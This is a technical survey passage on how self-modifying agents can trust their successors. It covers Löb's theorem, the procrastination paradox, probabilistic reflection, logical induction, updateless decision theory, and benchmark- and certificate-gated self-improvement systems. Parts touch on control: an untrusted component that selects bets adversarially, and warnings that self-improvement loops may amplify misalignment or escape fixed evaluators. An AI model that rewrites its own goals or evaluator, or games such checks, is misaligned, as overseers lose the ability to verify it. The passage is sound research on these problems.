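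The fixed fallback matters because an agent without one may have nothing safe to do when a proof fails. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine lacks one, because its alternative to a rewrite is to continue as the same machine. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case it might later accept any rewrite, including the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the machine therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

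Herreshoff's repair brings the paradox back. At step n, an agent that reasons in T–n checks that n doesn't encode a contradiction in ZFC and obtains the soundness schema for T–(n+1). It can then prove that its successor will either press the button or have a correct proof that someone later will. So it waits, as does every agent after it. Fallenstein showed in a separate note that an attempt to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same defect.

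An agent that uses Tκ does press the button. Its goal has to be stated in terms of κ, so let the goal be that someone presses the button within κ steps, where zero steps means now. By the earlier argument, the agent can leave the task to its successor if κ is greater than 0, but waiting fails if κ is 0. Tκ proves only statements that are true for every ordinary value of κ, including 0, so it cannot prove that waiting reaches the goal.

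The problem matters even if every real line of agents is finite. A known deadline does break the argument, because the last agent before it has nobody to pass the task to. But the agents may still waste all the time up to the deadline, and a designer may not know how long the line will last. More importantly, a person sees at once that nobody presses the button if each agent leaves it to the next. An agent that can prove someone will press it has a faulty method of reasoning, and it may apply the same method to other questions.

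### Theories with only nonstandard models

Other series have the same fault as Herreshoff's. Yudkowsky's short technical note *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next theory is sound, then every theory in the series has only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model contains these numbers and others that come after all of them. *Integers can be infinite* proves that PA has nonstandard models. The proof adds to PA a new name, a, and infinitely many axioms stating that a is not 0, not 1, not 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms. If the last one it used stated that a is not 1,000,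 reading a as 1,001 would make every axiom in the proof true, so they could not lead to a contradiction. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent and has a model, in which a cannot be reached by counting from 0.

*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* considers three extra numbers that form a loop, so that adding 1 leads from the first to the second, then to the third, and back to the first. PA's induction axioms rule this out, because they imply that no number equals itself plus 3. But PA's axioms do not rule out the extra number *a*. The model that contains *a* also contains *a* + 1, *a* + 2 and so on, as well as *a* − 1, *a* − 2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, because adding or subtracting two ordinary numbers never gives *a*.

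The button example shows why the theorem holds. The theories are T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and agent i uses Tᵢ. Agent i presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent will press it.

Tᵢ can prove that agent i+1 either presses the button or has a proof in the next theory that an agent after it will. Tᵢ also proves that the next theory is sound, so it proves that some agent after i presses the button in either case. Agent i therefore waits. The same argument applies to every agent, so nobody presses the button.

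All the theories now prove a false statement about the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers aren't a model of any of them. If the theories are consistent, they still have models, but in each model the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number. The agents expect a press at a time after every step they could actually reach. The argument also assumes that the language of arithmetic can describe the whole series, which doesn't really restrict agents that have to compute which theory to give their successors.

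If ZFC is consistent, every check that an agent using T–n can carry out will succeed, yet the agent is certain that some check will fail. The theorem explains this belief. Under the same assumption, the number that codes a contradiction in ZFC comes after all ordinary numbers in a model of T–0.

Consistency therefore isn't enough for this kind of trust. A sound theory can justify trust in all the theorems of another sound theory, as T+1 does for T, but in an infinite sequence of sound theories, each one cannot do this for the next. A designer who wants an endless line of agents with sound theories has to let each agent trust only some of what its successor proves.

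### Trusting only that the successor is consistent

Fallenstein's technical note describes a series of sound theories in which the trust is limited in this way. Call them C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Each Cₙ is PA plus one further axiom:

> If n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The condition is the one Herreshoff used, but the conclusion is weaker. As before, an agent checks its own number and then knows that the next theory is consistent, but not that it is sound. If ZFC is consistent, then all the theories in the series are too, which makes every added axiom true and the theories sound. The theorem about nonstandard models does not apply because no theory in the series proves that the next one is sound.

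For some goals, a predecessor only needs to know that the next theory is consistent. Suppose the environment is a computer whose behavior PA can calculate, and the successor has a proof in C₁ that the registers will never hold a wrong pair. If a wrong pair did appear, it would appear at some particular step, say step 500. Calculating the first 500 steps in C₁ would then prove that the registers do hold a wrong pair, contradicting the successor's proof. The predecessor, reasoning in C₀, knows that C₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the registers will never hold a wrong pair.

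This works for Π₁ statements, which have the form "for every step t, such-and-such holds at t", where a calculation can settle each case. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world, which fails only if the world is destroyed at some definite time. The safety half of the register agent's criterion also has this form. Because the theories T–n are consistent, they likewise never prove a false Π₁ statement. Their false statement about ZFC is that a certain number exists, which no finite calculation can refute.

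"Someone will eventually press the button" is also a claim that something exists, namely a step at which someone presses it. A consistent theory can prove this even if nobody ever presses, as the procrastinating agents show. A predecessor that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent cannot rely on such a proof, so it presses the button itself. The workshop post lists this series, as the Consistency Waterfall, among the designs that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

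Agents in this line still lose theorems. C₀ proves that C₁ is consistent, which C₁ itself cannot prove. But the loss does not accumulate as it does in the chain from T+3. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and in this series the ordinal can only fall or stay the same. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so it must stop falling after finitely many handovers, and all later agents then have similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is the same from the start and equals that of PA, but had not checked this.

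The same idea became part of the 2015 report on Vingean reflection. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the agents in that report have a suggester and a verifier and use a descending chain of formal systems, each of which can prove the next one consistent.

The restriction to Π₁ goals seems to exclude most of what people would want an agent to accomplish, since a useful agent has to bring things about as well as avoid disasters. Adding a deadline helps, because a calculation can then settle whether the goal is met. For example, if a consistent successor proves that someone presses the button within a thousand steps, its predecessor can rely on that proof.

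Fallenstein and Soares found a less abrupt way to include positive goals. Their agent receives some utility at every step, and later utility counts for less, so the total is finite even over infinitely many steps. The agent has to prove that an action's total is at least as high as the fallback's. No single calculation can settle this, because the totals depend on infinitely many steps, but it can be broken into finite comparisons. Each comparison counts the action's utility up to some step and assumes the maximum possible afterwards, while it counts the fallback's utility up to some step and assumes none afterwards. If the action is worse than the fallback, one of these comparisons will eventually show it. The claim that the action passes every comparison is therefore a Π₁ statement, and the agent can trust a successor that proves it.

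Discounting also removes the incentive to procrastinate. If pressing the button is worth 1 now, 1/2 at the next step and 1/4 at the step after that, waiting can never be worth more than 1/2, so a sound theory will not prove that waiting is as good as pressing now. However, the discount makes the agent care when the button is pressed, which the original agent did not. If the designer added the discount only to make the proof work, the agents can trust their successors only because the first agent was given a different goal.

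## Trust based on expected utility instead of proof

An agent that maximizes expected utility runs its successor if it expects a better result from doing so than from any alternative, so it doesn't need a proof that the successor is safe. Suppose such an agent faces the two registers and believes that any pair its successor writes has a 99 percent chance of being correct. It then expects to gain $9.80 whenever the successor writes a pair, which is better than leaving the registers at 0.

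To justify the 99 percent figure, the predecessor needs a general belief about its successor, for instance that the successor is right about 99 percent of the time when it is 99 percent sure. This belief resembles the soundness schema, with confidence in place of proof, so Löb's theorem might cause trouble here too.

### Why Löb's argument fails for probabilities

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Let P(φ) be the probability a system assigns to φ, and suppose the system can also reason about P. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a system that can prove "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" would also be able to prove φ.

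The original proof used a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The natural substitute is a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ". The argument also needs the system to know what it believes. A theory that proves L can also prove that it has done so, but a system that reasons about its own probabilities knows them only approximately. If P(L) is at least 0.951, the system can be nearly certain that P(L) is at least 0.95, but it always needs some small margin.

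Now suppose that P(L) is at least 0.951. The system is then nearly certain that P(L) ≥ 0.95. It also gives a high probability to L, according to which φ follows. Together these give φ a probability of at least 0.9, and by assumption φ is then true. So the system has proved this:

> If P(L) ≥ 0.951, then φ.

To prove L, it would need this:

> If P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ.

A smaller margin narrows the gap but never closes it, so the system never proves L, and without L it has no proof of φ.

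A simple counterexample shows that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced by "has probability at least 0.9", which the failed proof alone does not show. Let φ be 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 is not 1, so it can prove that it gives this fact a probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.1. It can then prove "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held here, the system could prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do. A proof-based agent cannot prove the corresponding statement, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would then have proved its own consistency.

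All this assumes that some system can reason about its own probabilities in this way without contradicting itself.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced such a system, developed by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is false".

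A version of this sentence for probabilities is "the probability of this sentence is less than 30 percent". If a system assigns it exactly 30 percent and knows this, the sentence is false and should have probability 0. If the system assigns it 29 percent and knows this, the sentence is true and should have probability 1. The system can avoid this contradiction if it knows its probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. It then assigns the sentence 30 percent and is certain that this number lies between 29.99 and 30.01. It also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the number is slightly below 30, which is consistent with the probability it assigns the sentence.

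Christiano and his coauthors required this of every sentence φ and every pair of fractions a and b:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They called it a reflection principle. The inequalities in its first half need to be strict, because otherwise a system that assigned φ a probability of exactly a would be certain that this probability was greater than a. A reader who commented on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quoted a version that lets P(φ) equal a or b in that half.

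The proof that such a system exists relies on a fixed-point theorem, which gives no way to compute the system. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post that presented the result, warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving the obstacle would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

The principle also describes the system from the outside, so an observer can see that the system's opinions about itself are nearly right. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that the system cannot assign positive probability to being both coherent and right about itself in this way, even though it can be certain of its coherence alone.

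### Learning to trust later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. The probability of a statement φ on a given day is that day's market price for a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

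This requirement alone makes the prices sensible in many ways. If the theorems in an easily generated list kept selling for 60 cents a share, a trader could buy a share in each, wait for the proofs, and collect the difference forever. So the prices have to approach $1, often long before anyone could find the proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he starts to believe new ones that he can't hope to verify soon. A predecessor would like to be able to trust a cleverer successor's conclusions in the same way.

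If a theory is consistent, the inductor also learns to expect no contradiction within any time limit it can compute. This is weaker than believing the theory is consistent forever, but stronger than what a proof-based agent gets in general.

A logical inductor doesn't expect its later probabilities to be higher or lower on average than its present ones. If it expected its probability for a sentence φ to rise tomorrow, it would already have raised it today. But this property is too weak to count as trust. Suppose the inductor gives φ a probability of 50 percent, and expects to discover the truth later and then believe φ if it is false and reject it if it is true. Its expected later probability is still 50 percent, so the property holds even though the inductor expects its later beliefs to be wrong.

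A better candidate for trust would be this:

> P now(φ, given that P later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If the agent learned that it would later be more than 90 percent sure of φ, it would now be at least about 90 percent sure. This also fails for the paradoxical sentences. For example, φ could say that the agent's later probability for φ will be below 90 percent. Anyone who learns that this probability will be above 90 percent knows that φ is false. The earlier self judges φ more accurately than the later one only because it has exact information about the later one's beliefs.

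The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove therefore blurs the information slightly. Let I be 1 if the later probability of φ is clearly above p, 0 if it is clearly below, and something in between over a narrow range around the threshold. Let φ count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with E for today's expectation:

> E(φ × I) is at least about p × E(I).

Among the cases where the later self is more than p sure of φ, the earlier self expects φ to be true at least about a fraction p of the time. In the register example, let φ say that the later self has chosen the correct pair, and let p be 99 percent. If the later self writes a pair only when it is clearly more than 99 percent sure, the earlier self expects to gain at least about $9.80 each time, even though it doesn't know which pair the later self will write and neither self has to use a weaker theory.

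The approximation in "at least about" can be poor on any given day, because the guarantee holds only in the long run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concedes that the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Another theorem in *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices on day 23 are replaced with useless ones, such as all 0s. An agent that has to decide today whether to hand over the registers can't tell from the theory whether today is one of the bad days. The guarantee also covers only later stages of the same inductor, not a successor that runs a rewritten program. A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so someone still has to specify how the agent should act on them.

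### Trust as not wanting to modify

In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport defined trust in terms of decisions. Under their definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times or two separate agents.

Unlike proof-based trust, this definition of trust depends on which modifications are available. An agent that can't modify anything trusts every agent. An agent that expects its successor to lose $1,000 still trusts it if every available modification would lose more.

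The definition also applies to people. Someone who lives with an AI system can ask whether they would want its decisions to be different. An AI system that trusts people in this sense does not want to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down. The draft's theorems cover only the simplest case, in which an agent considers modifying itself.

### Two games in which an agent distrusts itself

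Even there, trust can fail between two moments of one agent that have the same utility function, and without any help from Löb's theorem.

The first game is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads, and otherwise nothing. Before the flip, a commitment to pay has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. But once the coin has landed on heads, an agent that pays loses $10 and gains nothing.

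Under the two most popular theories of rational choice, the agent should refuse at that point. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for, but both rely on what the agent knows when it chooses. An agent that follows either theory will want to rewire itself before the flip so that it won't refuse, and would pay any amount below $45 to do so. The later self values money as much as the earlier one and understands the rules equally well, and differs only in having seen how the coin landed. The earlier self can predict exactly what the later one will do, so the conflict doesn't come from difficulty in foreseeing the successor's actions.

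Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant to remove this conflict. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent calculates the expected utility of each action available in its present situation, using the prior, the probabilities it started with. For the mugging, it evaluates "I pay when the coin lands on heads" by the probabilities from before the flip, calculates an expected value of $45, and pays.

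UDT 1.0 has trouble with a second game. An experimenter offers the agent a red button and a green button. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and lets it choose again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

Let q be the probability that the other self presses green, and suppose that the agent's own choice doesn't affect q. Pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above 1/3. If the agent puts q at 20 percent, green is worth $2 and red $4, so it presses red both times and earns $5. An agent that could rewire its second self to press green, and then press green itself, would earn $10, so it prefers to modify its second self even though they have exactly the same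 goal.

Knowing its own decision rule fully wouldn't help the agent. If it is certain that its other self will press red, then red is the best choice for both selves, and the belief is correct. The same is true of green, so the agent can be right about itself and still be stuck with the worse outcome. It would do better if it couldn't tell the two rounds apart, because a single choice would then determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

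Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. It compares "green in both rounds", "red in both rounds" and the two policies that use one of each, and chooses green in both rounds.

### Theorems for two versions of updateless choice

The first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Its one assumption, Policy Fairness, is that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. A world that punishes walking east is fair in this sense, since the agent can walk west. The assumption rules out worlds that punish programs for being written in C++ instead of Python, where no agent could be expected to keep its design.

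The proof starts with any policy that includes a self-modification, such as one in which a robot resolders its own circuits so that it will press green later. Another policy has the same outward behavior, but the robot only pretends to solder and then chooses to press green. Policy Fairness implies that the second policy is just as good, so the first can't be strictly better.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 works out every future action in one large calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. This goes against the Vingean principle. UDT 1.0, which makes one decision at a time, looks more realistic.

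The second theorem is that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold. Policy Coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The button game violates this when q is 20 percent, because pressing green in both rounds is the best policy even though each green press looks worse than red.

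With the assumption, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself. The policy that only pretends to do so is equally good overall, so its action in the present situation must look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

Here the agent does decide one step at a time, but its trust comes almost directly from the Policy Coordination assumption. The draft describes this assumption as bold and unjustifiable, because it more or less amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good.

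### The proof of the third theorem

The third theorem has the same conclusion about UDT 1.0, but the agent has to reason about how its later self decides. The theorem's five assumptions are easiest to state for an agent that chooses something now and will choose again later. One assumption has "argmax" in its name, which is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and it cannot force a further self-modification.
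- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewiring the later self to do x is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire it when it is going to do x anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. If the agent supposes only that its later self will do its half of the best pair, whatever that is, and acts as well as it can now, it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
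- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the later half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its later self will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0. It need not know which action that will be.

The proof starts with the value of rewiring the later self to do some action x. At each step it replaces the current value with one that is equal or higher, until it reaches the value of an ordinary action. "Best action now" means the best one that involves no self-modification.

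| Expected utility of | Compared with the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring the later self to do x | | |
| Pretending to rewire it, if it will do x anyway | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The best action now, if the later self will do x | Equal or higher | Pretending is one of the ordinary actions |
| The best pair of actions, now and later | Equal or higher | x is one of the later actions |
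| The best action now, if the later self will do its half of the best pair | Equal or higher | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The best action now, if the later self will do whatever looks best on its own | Equal | Action Coordination |
| The best action now | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last step works because the agent is already certain that its later self will do what looks best by its own rule, so it learns nothing by supposing this. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. Since x could be any action, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

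The button game again shows what the assumptions exclude. If the agent expects its other self to press red, then red looks best as the second press on its own, but the best pair of presses ends in green. Action Coordination therefore fails, and the proof stops at the second-to-last line. The proof cannot succeed for this agent, because the agent would rewire itself.

The paper also proves, in an appendix, a variant that assumes more about coordination. In that variant, learning what the agent does in one situation must never change what is best in another.

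### Knowing the value of an unknown move

The draft counts the third theorem as Vingean because the predecessor doesn't have to know what its later self will do. But Demski and colleagues criticize the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the agent's estimate of the unknown choice to be at least as high as the value of the actual best choice, which is stronger than the reasonable belief that whatever its later self picks will be the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

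An agent that overestimates its later self also satisfies the requirement, and will leave that self alone because of this mistake. The agent still "does not prefer to modify" its later self, but this attitude lacks the justification that a proof would have given it.

Another weakness is that the assumptions contain expectations about expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano and his coauthors made this possible in 2013, but not in a way that anyone could compute. The limits on self-modification are also severe. The authors expect that others can relax them but not remove them, at least for agents that learn, because an agent that permanently changes itself affects infinitely many later choices and will never have seen all the consequences.

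They would like to rebuild the theory on logical induction, which handles an agent's uncertainty about its own calculations. This creates a new problem for an updateless agent, which acts on commitments that its prior would have favored. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that stuck to them would be deferring to an earlier version of itself that had done very little reasoning.

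A variation on counterfactual mugging suggests how the agent should behave instead. Omega uses a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely, and first shows the agent some practice flips. In one version, Omega asks only what the agent would do after the flips it has actually seen. The best policy is to estimate the bias from those flips and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays out according to how often the agent would pay across all the practice flips it might have seen. The best policy is to ignore the practice flips and always pay, because the coin is fair on average.

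So even an updateless agent uses evidence when it has no good reason to ignore it. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of further thinking the same way, but they don't yet know how to arrange this. It isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent learns by calculating. Sam Eisenstat suggests treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation and imposing extra conditions on its opinions about such lists. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few similar conditions would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

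### An error that averages out

An unreviewed note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that Demski and colleagues liked least. It starts from the fact that the proof of the third theorem uses this assumption only once. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is too low by ε, the rest of the proof doesn't enlarge the error. The agent may then prefer to modify itself, but only by a margin of at most ε.

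The next step is to make ε shrink as the agent learns. The note uses a kind of agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. It acts on hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a predicted payoff, and it keeps testing whether the payoffs arrive. The agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly. The note argues that its average error goes to zero if its estimates follow the payoffs it receives and its probabilities for comparisons between actions match how often those comparisons turn out to be true.

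The coordination problem from the button game remains, and the note gives different solutions with different drawbacks. One is to assume that what the agent does in one situation doesn't change the probability of what it does in another, and that one action is best now whatever the later self does. A weaker condition applies only to the action the agent actually takes. Under that condition, the agent has no lasting reason to modify itself, but it may have settled on a policy that is not the best available.

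The remaining option is for the agent to explore, committing to try every pair of actions infinitely often while the share of rounds it spends on this falls toward zero. It then finds the best pair as long as each pair's average payoff stays the same over time, with no further assumptions about how payoffs depend on the two actions. It can learn the value of an irreversible modification without carrying it out, by pretending to modify itself and then taking the action that the modification would have forced. An agent that chooses only once cannot explore, and exploring the registers would mean writing wrong pairs on purpose at $1,000 each.

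An average error that approaches zero also permits mistakes that never stop. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so its average error approaches zero. But if one of those modifications can't be undone, the later rounds in which the agent would have been right may never happen. This is a serious limitation for a result about self-modification, even if the argument is correct.

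The note still considers only changes that fix a single later action. It also assumes that the predecessor and the successor share one set of probabilities, produced by one inductor. A successor with its own inductor would have its own probabilities, and the note leaves that case open.

### One utility function throughout

All the theorems in Demski and colleagues' draft use one utility function u and one prior p. The self-modifications change what the agent does in some situation, but never what it values. The third theorem assumes that the later self's decision procedure maximizes the expected value of the same u. If the successor had the utility function that adds $2,000 for a 3 in the first register, this assumption would be false, and the predecessor would have good reason to rewire it.

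The theorems therefore describe trust between selves that already share a goal. They help explain why an agent would leave such a later self alone, but they don't give the agent a way to find out whether a given successor has its goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft gives an example of what can happen to an agent that skips this question. The agent accepts any proposal with an expected payoff of at least $20. One available bet pays $50 or $10, depending on a coin that the agent cannot see. At even odds the bet is worth $30 (the draft says $25), and either figure passes the test. But the proposals come from an untrusted component that can see the coin and suggests the bet only when it will pay $10, so the agent gets $10 every time it accepts.

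The figure of $30 is correct for a bet that comes up at random but wrong for one that this component proposes, because the proposal is itself evidence about the coin. An agent that took this into account would value the proposed bet at $10 and turn it down. If the component had the same knowledge but shared the agent's goal, it would propose the bet only when it paid $50, and the agent would do well to accept without looking at the coin.

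To value a proposal correctly, the agent has to know something about how the component selects it. The agent could read the component's code, if the code is simple enough, or keep a record of what past proposals paid. If the component ignored the coin, the chance of twenty proposals in a row each paying $10 would be about one in a million.

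## Tests, certificates and proofs used on self-improving AI systems

Several research groups have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and each program needs a rule for accepting a rewrite. Some use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. Others use statistical tests that share a limited allowance for error, or require a formal proof for every change.

### Admission by benchmark

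Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that a change to a complex AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model but hinder another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite this program.

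In each of 80 iterations, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent first attempts ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to 200. Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

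The rule therefore deliberately doesn't require improvement. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A predecessor that licensed only better successors would have rejected both and ended the line that led to the best agent.

The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gain carried over unevenly to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used during the search, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. In a comparison run where the first agent did all the rewriting, progress soon leveled off, so the later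 agents seem to have become better at rewriting as well.

The Polyglot score fell from 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. A drop like this is expected, because chance alone moves a 50-task score by about 7 points, and picking the highest of many such scores favors agents that scored well by chance.

These numbers measure how well an agent does coding tasks and provide very little evidence about its goal. A successor with the barnacle "today is Tuesday" would get full marks if it were tested on a Tuesday. Any continuity of purpose comes mainly from the design, which keeps the language model and the procedure for choosing parents fixed. But the rewritable program controls what the model reads and what happens to its output, and any goal in protected memory has the same weakness.

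Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, kept the full lineage of changes for people to review, and reported no harmful behavior.

Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), they can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion, which counted the effects of all later rewrites, but it is an estimate rather than the proof he wanted.

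### Certificates with a fixed error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure meant to limit the chance that a self-improving system ever adopts a change that doesn't improve it. The procedure separates searching for a promising change from deciding whether to adopt it. Once the search picks a candidate, the system freezes it, sets aside part of a fixed error budget, and compares the candidate with the current version on freshly drawn test cases.

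One test of whether a candidate is better than the current version works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction of the current sum, say half, on each test case. If only the candidate solves the case, the sum grows by half. If only the current version solves it, the sum shrinks by half. Otherwise nothing changes. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the tester can't expect to make money, and the chance that the sum ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. So if a system adopts a candidate only when the sum reaches $40, a candidate that is no better has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being adopted. The tester can check the sum after every case and stop at any time, whereas an ordinary significance test is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand.

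Let α₁, α₂ and so on be the error allowed at the first attempt, the second and so on. If they add up to no more than δ, then:

> P(the system ever adopts a change that is no improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

Errors at different attempts don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. Failed attempts also use up the error budget.

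If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. One option is δ/(k(k + 1)) for attempt number k. Biswa Sengupta proposed a slower decline in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026):

> δ / (3.39 · k · log²(k + 1))

The constant matters. With 2 in place of 3.39, the allowances would add up to about 1.69 times the budget. With a total budget of 5 percent, the schedules allow these chances of error:

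| Attempt | Equal shares for 1,000 attempts | δ/(k(k + 1)) | Sengupta's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 33 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 202,000 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 3.2 million |

The number of comparisons needed grows much more slowly than the allowed error rate shrinks. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90 percent chance of confirming a one-point improvement at an error rate of 1 in 40, and about 631,000 are enough at 1 in 20 million. The size of the improvement matters far more, since a ten-point improvement needs only a hundredth as many comparisons at either error rate.

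In one experiment, the system could change a single setting of a numerical integration program, and the true effect of every change was known. In 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs, a quick screening test on eight cases admitted at least one change that was not an improvement. With certificates, this happened in none of the runs. However, the final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, and the runs needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed 5 percent error at each attempt, with no error budget shared across attempts, did just as well with fewer comparisons. In simulations with noisier effects, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with errors from between 3 and 4 percent to 0.2 percent or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the systems missed more real improvements.

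In a trial of the procedure on an image classifier, the system compared the first candidate with the current version on 25,000 sampled images. The candidate corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and made 954 new ones, so the system adopted it. The next candidate, trained from the adopted version, scored 0.4 points higher during development. On a fresh sample, it corrected 401 errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the version it had.

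With probability at least 1 − δ, a score that people chose in advance never falls from one adopted version to the next, but only if the score and the conditions under which it is measured stay the same. Wu and colleagues concede that accounting for errors "cannot repair a misspecified objective". The candidate also has no access to the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Their system drops the naturalistic principle because it can improve anything except its own evaluator.

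### The same idea in a coding agent

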